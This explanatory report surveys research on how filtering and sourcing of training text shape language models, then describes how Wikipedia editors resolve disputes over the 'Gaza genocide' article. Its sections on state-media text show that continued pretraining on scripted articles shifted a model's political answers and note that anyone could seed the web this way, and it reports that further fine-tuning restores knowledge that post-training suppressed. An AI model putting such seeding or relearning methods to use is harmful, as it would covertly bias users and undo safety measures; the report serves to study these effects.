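Some of the general rise may be legitimate. The rating instructions reward coherent, well-organised writing, and rewriting can make a muddled page easier to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some errors, so the two versions did not always contain the same information. More than nine in ten rejected pages still failed after rewriting. Style alone rarely gets a page past the filter, but in a corpus of billions of pages it does so often enough to matter, especially if someone is writing pages to pass it.

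The classifier's errors come partly from the ratings it was trained on. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. On the 0 to 5 scale, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, the rating model in this study. The documents came from those whose scores had changed most when they were rewritten, so the gap can't be generalized to FineWeb as a whole. But it suggests that the model overrates the kind of text whose score can be raised by a change in style.

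The educational standard also changes the mix of subjects. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu sample had much more about teaching, history and culture, and less about business and law, entertainment, and travel. A guide to tenancy law may be reliable and formal but still score poorly, because grade schools don't teach the subject.

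### Harmlessness

C4's word list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. Long documents are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

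Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity, and some of the documents it removed for such mentions were about same-sex marriage.

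In the best-known result, Dodge and colleagues used software that estimates a text's dialect from its words. They found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The software was trained on tweets and census data, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), people checked its results. Of the texts it gave a 50–60% probability of being African American English, 55.3% had no identifiable features of the dialect. Many of these were lists of search terms or rap artists' names. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Black Americans' own writing the list removed. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger, because the same study tracked grammatical features of the dialect and found that the list made every one of them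 rarer in C4.

Newer filters have not removed the problem. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to mainstream White English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, although its formal style might have been expected to produce the same bias. The study also found that the word list removed many texts that annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyping, as its users intended, but the annotators agreed very little about which texts those were.

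Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data, and tested seven filters of the kinds described in those reports. They collected about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people from each of five samples of Common Crawl, then measured the share each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

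| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
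| Quality, WebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that filtering for harm makes women more underrepresented. Their figures support this for the word lists and for two of the three toxicity classifiers, but the third, Perspective, treated the groups almost equally. Part of the gap is what the filters' users intended, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed.

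The two quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Used alone, the WebText filter would raise women's share of all mentions from 21% to 25%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality filters are poor at finding harmful text, so the loss of men's mentions is not a side effect of removing harm. This is reasonable in a study of harm reduction, but measuring whom the finished corpus mentions requires counting the effects of both kinds of filter.

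The same experiment tested whether a quality filter can also work as a harm filter. The quality filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. (The paper gives the share of flagged sentences that survived as 93.5% in its text and 90.5% in a table.) A quality filter can also make the opposite error and remove good text because its subject is taboo, and some developers now check for this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes well-written documents on taboo subjects among the difficult cases for testing its quality classifier.

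Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four harm filters. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Because sentences that no filter flagged are left out, these figures don't measure what share of all mentions of each group the list would remove. The HateBase list, which consists mainly of racist and misogynist terms, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

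Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged, such as a sentence on how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier marked as toxic. All four filters passed an advertisement for sexual webcam shows. The sample included many sentences chosen because automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

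### The case for filtering

The strongest evidence for quality filters is that models trained on filtered text do better on tests, as models trained on FineWeb-Edu did on MMLU and ARC. Filtering also saves computation. In Penedo and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best public corpus needed about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

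How much a filter helps depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a corpus whose classifier, like Dolma 3's, was trained on instructions and Reddit explanations. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and another test of school knowledge, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. The developers chose a blend of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. Penedo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they measured how well models predicted different kinds of text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu better predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while those trained on unfiltered FineWeb better predicted Reddit, general web pages and tweets in African American English.

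An experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues helps to explain the gains. They used a small reference set to select the best-scoring fifth of a web corpus, which gave them a "high-quality" set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. They then used the set as the reference for a second round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% of the results did better, scoring 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, which is a more modest defence than the phrase "high quality" implies. But their models usually kept improving as the filter became stricter, so a developer who follows the benchmarks will remove much more than spam.

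The benchmark evidence for harm filters is weaker. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. In its own experiments, adding text from the forum 4chan to C4 made the pretrained models more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. Harm filters have to be justified mainly by the outputs they keep a model from learning to produce.

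Critics of filters also have to consider that keeping everything is itself a choice about what a model learns from, with its own winners and losers. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that developers of the RefinedWeb corpus discarded around half of the crawled documents for not being in English and 24% of the remainder for poor quality. A developer who kept everything would weight each kind of text by how much of it people and their software had put online, so the operators of spam sites would gain the most.

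An unfiltered crawl doesn't represent everyone who speaks a language either, because removing filters can't add text that the crawler never found. Most of the filters in *Data Caricatures* scored transcripts of natural African American speech higher than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. The study suggests that the choice of sources may affect how the dialect is represented in a corpus more than the filters do.

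## How the choice of training text changes what a model says

Filters and weights change a corpus, but the public only uses the model trained on it. A lopsided corpus matters to users if it makes the model's answers lopsided too, and researchers have looked for that effect in several ways.

Some researchers measure the training text and the model's answers and check whether they are correlated, which leaves open whether one caused the other. Others train models that differ only in their training text. This can establish a cause, but the cost usually restricts them to small models. Still others audit commercial models by asking them questions from outside. An audit records what users really get, but the auditors don't know what text the model learned from, so they have to infer why it answers as it does.

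### Left- and right-leaning text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026) makes the most direct comparison of political text with political answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues drew random samples from Dolma 3, RefinedWeb (the corpus behind the Falcon models), the Pile (the corpus behind Pythia) and the data used in Olmo 3's later training stages. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and "neutral" included documents with no political content.

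| Data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolma 3, final selection | Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

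Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row, but the highest ratios belong to the post-training data. In the text used before post-training, the ratio runs from 1.66 to 2.55, and about 95% of documents are neutral. (A ratio above one doesn't prove unfairness, since what balance would require is a separate question.)

The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning items but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a set of news articles that people had already labelled. Ceron and colleagues also matched documents to 94 popular US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matching documents, depending on the corpus, but this adds less support than it seems to because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were classed as left-leaning.

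To compare text with answers, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. They calculated the stance of a corpus on each issue as

(*S* − *O*) ÷ (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. For the models, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, put each one in 72 different ways and collected 30 answers each time. They then correlated the two sets of stances for seven pairings of a model with a dataset. The average correlation was 0.88.

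That figure rests on very few data points, since each of the seven correlations compares only eight pairs of numbers, one per policy issue. Five of the seven correlations involve versions of Olmo 3. The correlation between Pythia and the Pile is 0.66 and not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.93.

The comparison also can't show that Falcon's politics came from the particular corpus its developers chose, because the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average on the same eight issues. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Dolma 3 about as well as they match RefinedWeb.

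The 0.96 is also evidence against strong claims for curation. Teams that used different sources and filters ended up with text that leans the same way on all eight issues. The strength of the leaning varied, most clearly on foreign policy and free-market economics, where the Pile and RefinedWeb differed from both Dolma 3 datasets. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves the direction of a corpus's politics but changes its strength on some issues. Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb both start from Common Crawl, which may explain part of the similarity. The finding also concerns ordinary curation, which aims to improve benchmark scores, so it doesn't show what a developer could do by selecting text for its politics.

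### Scripted news from China

Chinese state media allows a cleaner test because researchers can trace some of it to its source. Newspapers in China print articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department has scripted. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses 530,694 of these articles and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Its six studies follow this text from training data to models' answers, though the researchers acknowledge that none is decisive on its own.

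Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that share long runs of words with the state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents did, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ran from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. There were 41 times as many matches as Chinese Wikipedia pages when they counted Wikipedia by web address, and 12 times as many when they matched Wikipedia by shared wording as well.

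Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a curator who blocked those sites would leave most of this text in the corpus.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. It gave five commercial models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the text was probably in the models' training data, but it doesn't show that the text changed the opinions they express.

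Only the third study changed what a model learned from. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years
- random CulturaX pages that matched neither source of state-coordinated text

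The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and gave each copy the same short training in following English instructions. Each copy then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. A result of 50% would mean no change. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

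The random web pages also pushed the answers in the government's favour, so part of the shift comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had the largest effect, including a larger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

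This is good evidence that a modest amount of text can shift a model, but the size of the shift may not carry over to commercial models. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and the training data contained little other Chinese text to dilute them. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens.

The fourth study therefore tested commercial models. GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers after translation, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model was the judge, the share for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2%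 for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in 952 questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or to Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A gap between languages has other possible explanations. For example, people who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English, even if no one scripted the news.

The sixth study partly addresses this by looking beyond China. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, with about 134 questions per country. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country and its leaders more favourably in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, their answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. Waight and colleagues then used the same languages to ask about the United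 States and China, and the pattern did not appear, so the result can't be explained by models describing all governments more favourably in some languages. It is still a correlation across 37 countries, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online.

Together, the studies make a good case that state control of the media already affects commercial models. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, and the audits find the pattern it would produce. The studies lack a large commercial model trained without the scripted text for comparison, because building one would cost far too much for academic researchers. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but anyone could try to influence models the same way by seeding the web with text.

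### The same tests on newer models

The audits used models from 2023 and 2024. The paper then spent almost a year and a half in review, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*. They have since repeated several of the studies on newer models and put the results online.

*Model Audit* repeats the comparison of Chinese and English on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six language models judged the answers, which reduces the risk that one judge's slant decided the result. Unlike the original study, the rerun drops every question that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, so for those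 two the result covers only about three-quarters of the test. *Cross-National Audit* again finds the link with press freedom in the same 37 countries.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that appears in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, describes China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English, which left little room for a gap between its English and Chinese answers. On questions about China, the judges preferred its Chinese answer only 59% of the time. *Cross-Model Audit* also compares different models in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

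### Publishers that leave the crawl

The balance of a corpus also changes when publishers withdraw from it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for state media and found 118 million articles. They count any outlet that a government owns, funds or heavily influences as state media, including both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

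This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but the 93% is a share of a very small category. State media of every kind made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows what happened:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets hardly gained between those two dates, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of web crawlers, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled pages changed much less. The size of the rise also depends on which year's classification is used. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, and using the 2022 classification instead gives a rise from 33% to 82%.

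State media supplies a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages. The share is 17.8% in Uyghur, with more than half of that from controlled outlets, and 7.8% in Belarusian. It is 7.7% in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, all from independent outlets. In these languages, a curator's decision about one or two publishers can noticeably change the text a model learns from.

Li and colleagues tested how state media affects models' answers when the models look it up, not when they are trained on it. They had four models look up state media, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. In half of the 16 set-ups, looking up state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia, which served as the answer key.

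*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines which news publishers restrict AI crawlers, using the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets. A website uses this file to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. The website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated every outlet for accuracy and political leaning.

Overall, 34.2% of the outlets blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. The share was 55.4% among outlets with a high rating for factual reporting, 8.4% among those with a mixed rating and 3.7% among those with a low one. Among neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. These figures count a small local site as much as a national newspaper, and they don't measure how much text is missing.

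The gap between left and right depends on how one measures political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. By that measure, 18.5% of balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones. By both measures, sites near the centre block most often.

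It is harder to tell how much blocking has changed FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that sources with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% of its tokens in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, while strongly right-leaning content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and strongly left-leaning content from 18.9% to 22.4%. They don't state what the left- and right-leaning figures are percentages of, and these are hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper, where strongly partisan sites of both kinds together account for 27.7% of tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. Partisan text increased in both sets of figures, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused it.

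They also tested whether the corpus had become less educational, but the share of FineWeb that scores high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A curator who watched only the educational score would have seen the corpus improve while its share of reliable news fell.

Open corpora may lose more text to these withdrawals than commercial ones. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block others.

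### Removing a subject on purpose

Some developers remove a subject from the training text to keep a model from learning something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works and what its drawbacks are. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on versions without text related to hazardous biology. They preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, and their strictest filter, which used a list of keywords, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage.

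The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed knowledge when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material, even though the filter removed one document in twelve. This result covers abilities unrelated to the removed text and is weak evidence about neighbouring parts of biology. The models were also small, and the team didn't train them to compete with the best models of their size.

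A finer filter can reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, but harmed other abilities less. The method worked better on larger models, and for the largest it slowed learning about medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power.

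These experiments show that leaving out a subject has a large and specific effect, but not that a curator could remove a political attitude as cleanly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A keyword list can find most documents about a branch of biology, whereas a favourable view of a government can turn up in a travel guide or a football report.

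General quality filters may matter less than their users assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful, models trained on an unfiltered pool eventually outperformed those trained with any of the filters tested. The experiments measured the models' performance, not their opinions. But if large developers loosen their quality filters in response, the mix of text in their corpora will depend more on who publishes freely online and who blocks crawlers.

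### How far post-training changes the result

A developer can use post-training to try to correct effects of pretraining that it dislikes. Researchers can study both stages in Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes the data and the intermediate models. Ceron and colleagues found that the model leaned in the same direction on the eight policy issues before and after post-training. Its stances were weaker before post-training, but some of that difference may be because a model without post-training is bad at answering survey questions.

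Post-training was unlikely to reverse the direction, since its data leaned the same way as the corpus, and more heavily. The result comes from one family of models, whose developer doesn't appear to have been trying to change their politics. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier deliberate attempts, which moved models' leanings slightly.

The Llama experiment also supports this. Every copy of the model went through instruction training in English after being trained on the Chinese articles, and the shift in its answers remained. But the instruction training had nothing to do with China, so the experiment shows only that general post-training doesn't remove a slant by itself.

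Developers that want a particular slant may have more success. Waight and colleagues compared an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, with GPT-4o and found R1's answers more favourable to China on 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek, which the Chinese government regulates directly, controls every stage of training, so the comparison can't show which stage produced the difference. A developer can also change answers without training, as xAI did when a change to Grok's response software steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

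*Deep Ignorance* contains the clearest test of which changes last. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the hazardous material and then received post-training to suppress it. The post-training method, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Both approaches initially worked about equally well. The team then trained both kinds of model further on WikiText, a harmless collection of Wikipedia articles. The post-trained models quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. The filtered models also resisted most of the effect of 10,000 steps of training on the subject that the filter had removed.

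Filtering was a weaker defence than circuit breaking when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. The filtered models could use the passage to answer correctly, while the models with circuit breaking mostly could not. None of the defences worked when the researchers both trained the models further and put a passage in the prompt.

Post-training therefore quickly changes how a model handles subjects its developer anticipated, but it can leave the underlying knowledge in place. This matters most for open models, which anyone can train further. Users can undo the developer's post-training easily, and sometimes by accident, but to restore what the developer left out of pretraining, they have to find the missing text and train the model on it.

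## How Wikipedia settles disputes over content

Developers mostly decide among themselves which text a model will learn from. Wikipedia's volunteer editors make similar choices about which accounts of a subject to include and how much space to give each, but they argue about those choices in public and under written rules. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou et al., 2025) reports over 15 billion article views a month across more than 300 language editions. Each edition has its own community and version of the rules, and most research concerns the English edition. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers but leaves editorial decisions to the volunteers, except in rare legal or safety cases.

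### Three rules about sources

English Wikipedia has three core rules on content. The first, neutral point of view, requires editors to represent fairly and proportionately all the significant views on a topic that reliable sources have published. Johnson and colleagues divide this rule into two parts, tone and due weight. To keep the tone neutral, editors attribute opinions to the people who hold them and state uncontested facts without attribution. Due weight means a view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, although that belief has its own article.

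The second rule, verifiability, requires that readers be able to check that a reliable source supports the claims in an article. The third, no original research, bars editors from adding analysis or conclusions that no reliable source has published.

Together, these rules turn a dispute about truth into a dispute about sources. Suppose two editors disagree about whether a government has committed genocide. The ban on original research prevents one of them from comparing casualty figures with the 1948 Genocide Convention and drawing her own conclusion, however good her argument is. She has to find scholars who have made the comparison and show how widely other scholars agree with them. Her opponent has to find better sources, or show that hers are unreliable or unrepresentative. The two may agree about what a journal article contains even if they never agree about whether there was a genocide.

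The drawback is that Wikipedia will repeat a mistake if most reliable sources make it. An editor who can prove a theory that almost nobody accepts has to publish the proof elsewhere first.

The sources may be biased. A government website may present only the official view, as Johnson and colleagues point out, but it is highly reliable on what that view is. Editors still have to decide which sources count on a given subject, and how much those sources must disagree before they treat a claim as opinion. The policy forbids them to present a seriously contested claim as fact or an uncontested fact as opinion. Since 2024 they have argued over whether to present the claim that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza as fact or as opinion.

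### The "Gaza genocide" article

A dispute usually begins when one editor changes a passage and another reverts (undoes) the change. They should then discuss it on the article's talk page. On articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, editors need an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, and they may revert only once a day.

These limits don't prevent every fight. In June 2024, English Wikipedia had two articles on the same Israeli operation at Nuseirat in Gaza. One described a hostage rescue and followed Israel's official account, while the other described a massacre and used figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. Editors on both sides kept reverting each other's edits to the articles until Wikipedia restricted who could edit them. In January 2025, after more discussion, editors merged the articles under the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".

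If the talk page doesn't settle a dispute, an editor can raise it on a noticeboard, a public page where people outside the dispute can join in. Separate noticeboards deal with neutrality and with the reliability of sources. In June 2024, for example, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

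A request for comment is more formal. An editor puts a specific question to the community, and participants state their positions and reasons. They call these contributions "!votes", meaning "not votes", because programmers use "!" for "not". An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion and decides what the consensus is, based on how many participants took each side and how well their arguments fit Wikipedia's rules. Editors use a similar procedure to change an article's title. The dispute over the genocide claim has gone through these procedures several times.

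| Date | Question | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Should "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" get a new title? | Discussion of the title | Renamed "Gaza genocide" |
| After the renaming | Was that discussion closed properly? | Review of the closure | Closure upheld |
| September 2024 | Does Gaza belong in the list of genocides? | Request for comment | Yes |
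| September 2024 | Should the new title change? | Discussion of the title | No, within days |
| January 2025 | Did editors in this area break rules of conduct? | Arbitration | Eight editors barred from the topic |
| Autumn 2025 | Should the first sentence attribute the claim of genocide? | Request for comment | No |

In the first discussion, opponents of the new title cited a rule against non-neutral titles. They argued that many sources documented disagreement with the allegation, according to Jewish Journal, a Los Angeles newspaper.

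The same newspaper's account of the next request for comment shows how a closure works. The list of genocides covered events that "significant scholarship" recognises as genocides, and supporters argued that Gaza qualified. Opponents thought the claim too disputed to state in Wikipedia's own voice, especially before the International Court of Justice had ruled. Stuart Marshall, a British editor, closed the discussion in favour of inclusion and gave his reasons in writing. He accepted that the matter was still contested, but found that academics who called it genocide clearly predominated in the sources cited in the discussion. He discarded the argument that the courts or the United Nations should decide, because Wikipedia follows scholarly sources. He also rejected one editor's claim that *The Economist* was more reliable than journals in "ideologically captured" fields.

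Because Marshall gave reasons, other editors could dispute them. Several told Jewish Journal anonymously that having more academics on one side proves little in a partisan field. They also objected to a survey of scholars' opinions that participants had used as evidence, because it included a newspaper opinion piece and an interview with Turkey's state-run news agency. Another editor defended the closure as normal practice, but still thought the sources were too weak for Wikipedia to state the claim in its own voice.

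The objection to the survey has some merit, since the side with more people searching will usually find more sources. Discounting a whole field because of its politics is harder to justify. Marshall told one critic that the community would first have to agree that a particular scientist or journal was unreliable, and nobody had shown that it had agreed.

An earlier change to the list's criterion may have mattered as much as the closure. Until April 2024, the list required scholarship to follow the Genocide Convention's legal definition. Dropping that requirement made the criterion easier to meet, because some scholars use broader definitions. The criterion shaped the result before the discussion began, much as a developer's choice of benchmarks shapes a corpus.

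An editor who objects to a closure can ask others to review it. The reviewers consider whether the closer read the discussion reasonably, and they shouldn't reargue the original dispute. Critics of the July 2024 renaming challenged its closure on procedural grounds and lost.

The final step is the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of 15 members (as of October 2025) whose decisions are binding. It rules on editors' behaviour and leaves the content of articles to the community. One editor told Jewish Journal that they hoped it would consider both the genocide claim and the behaviour of the people arguing about it, but its January 2025 decision covered only behaviour. The Committee barred six editors on the pro-Palestinian side and two on the pro-Israeli side from the topic. It also created a restriction that lets a sanctioned editor make at most a third of their edits in the area. The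 argument continued after the decision, and The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported nearly 60 kilobytes of comments on it by early February.

### Jimmy Wales's intervention

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales challenged the site's "Gaza genocide" article in November 2025 because its first sentence stated the claim of genocide as fact. A request for comment had recently upheld that wording. An editor had already locked the page on October 28 over other disputes, according to *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025), an Al Jazeera article.

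Wales wrote on the talk page that the article lacked a neutral point of view because the claim was "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). He wanted the opening to report the disagreement over the word "genocide" instead of taking a side. He also reminded editors that their consensus cannot override the neutrality policy, according to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*.

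Wales was right about the neutrality policy, but Wikipedia's editors decide what it requires in a particular sentence. He was by then chair emeritus of the Foundation, and could try to persuade them but not overrule them. His opponents replied that governments also deny other genocides that scholars accept, and that he could have made his case in the recent request for comment.

As of November 2026, the article still has the title "Gaza genocide", and its first sentence still describes the "intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel, without attribution. Later in the introduction, editors report that Israel and its supporters deny genocide, and describe a growing consensus among scholars, which some academics and countries dispute. The episode shows that a founder's standing isn't enough to win an argument about content. Whether the editors applied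 their policy correctly depends on whose disagreement makes a claim "seriously contested", which the policy doesn't fully settle.

### Evidence on how well the system works

One dispute can't show whether these procedures generally produce good articles. Johnson and colleagues explain that researchers can measure neutrality only by comparing Wikipedia with something else. The baseline editors aim for is the balance of views in reliable sources. If most reliable coverage of a politician is negative, a mostly negative article may still be neutral. Studying single edits can also mislead researchers, since editors with opposite leanings may correct each other.

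Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which has an interest in how researchers judge Wikipedia. The paper's baseline is fair for testing whether editors follow their own policy, but less useful for answering critics who say editors call the wrong sources reliable.

Earlier research suggests that Wikipedia has improved over time. The number of sentences without citations on English Wikipedia has fallen steadily over the past ten years. Once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it is likely to stay in articles falls to a third. Bias on US political topics also decreased during Wikipedia's first decade, particularly as editors created more articles and filled gaps.

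Disagreement among editors may help improve articles. In a 2019 study of articles on politics, social issues and science, Feng Shi and colleagues estimated editors' political leanings from how much each contributed to liberal and conservative articles. They then compared the mix of editors on each article with its quality. Politically mixed teams produced better articles than teams that leaned one way, most clearly on political subjects. The study can't fully establish that the mix of editors caused the difference, because a good article may also attract a wider range of editors.

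For a 2023 study of English Wikipedia, Sverrir Steinsson read articles from different periods and traced how editors had argued over ambiguous rules. The study suggests that as opponents of fringe theories won early disputes, supporters of those theories became discouraged and left, or the community removed them. The remaining editors could then more easily enforce a stricter interpretation of the rules.

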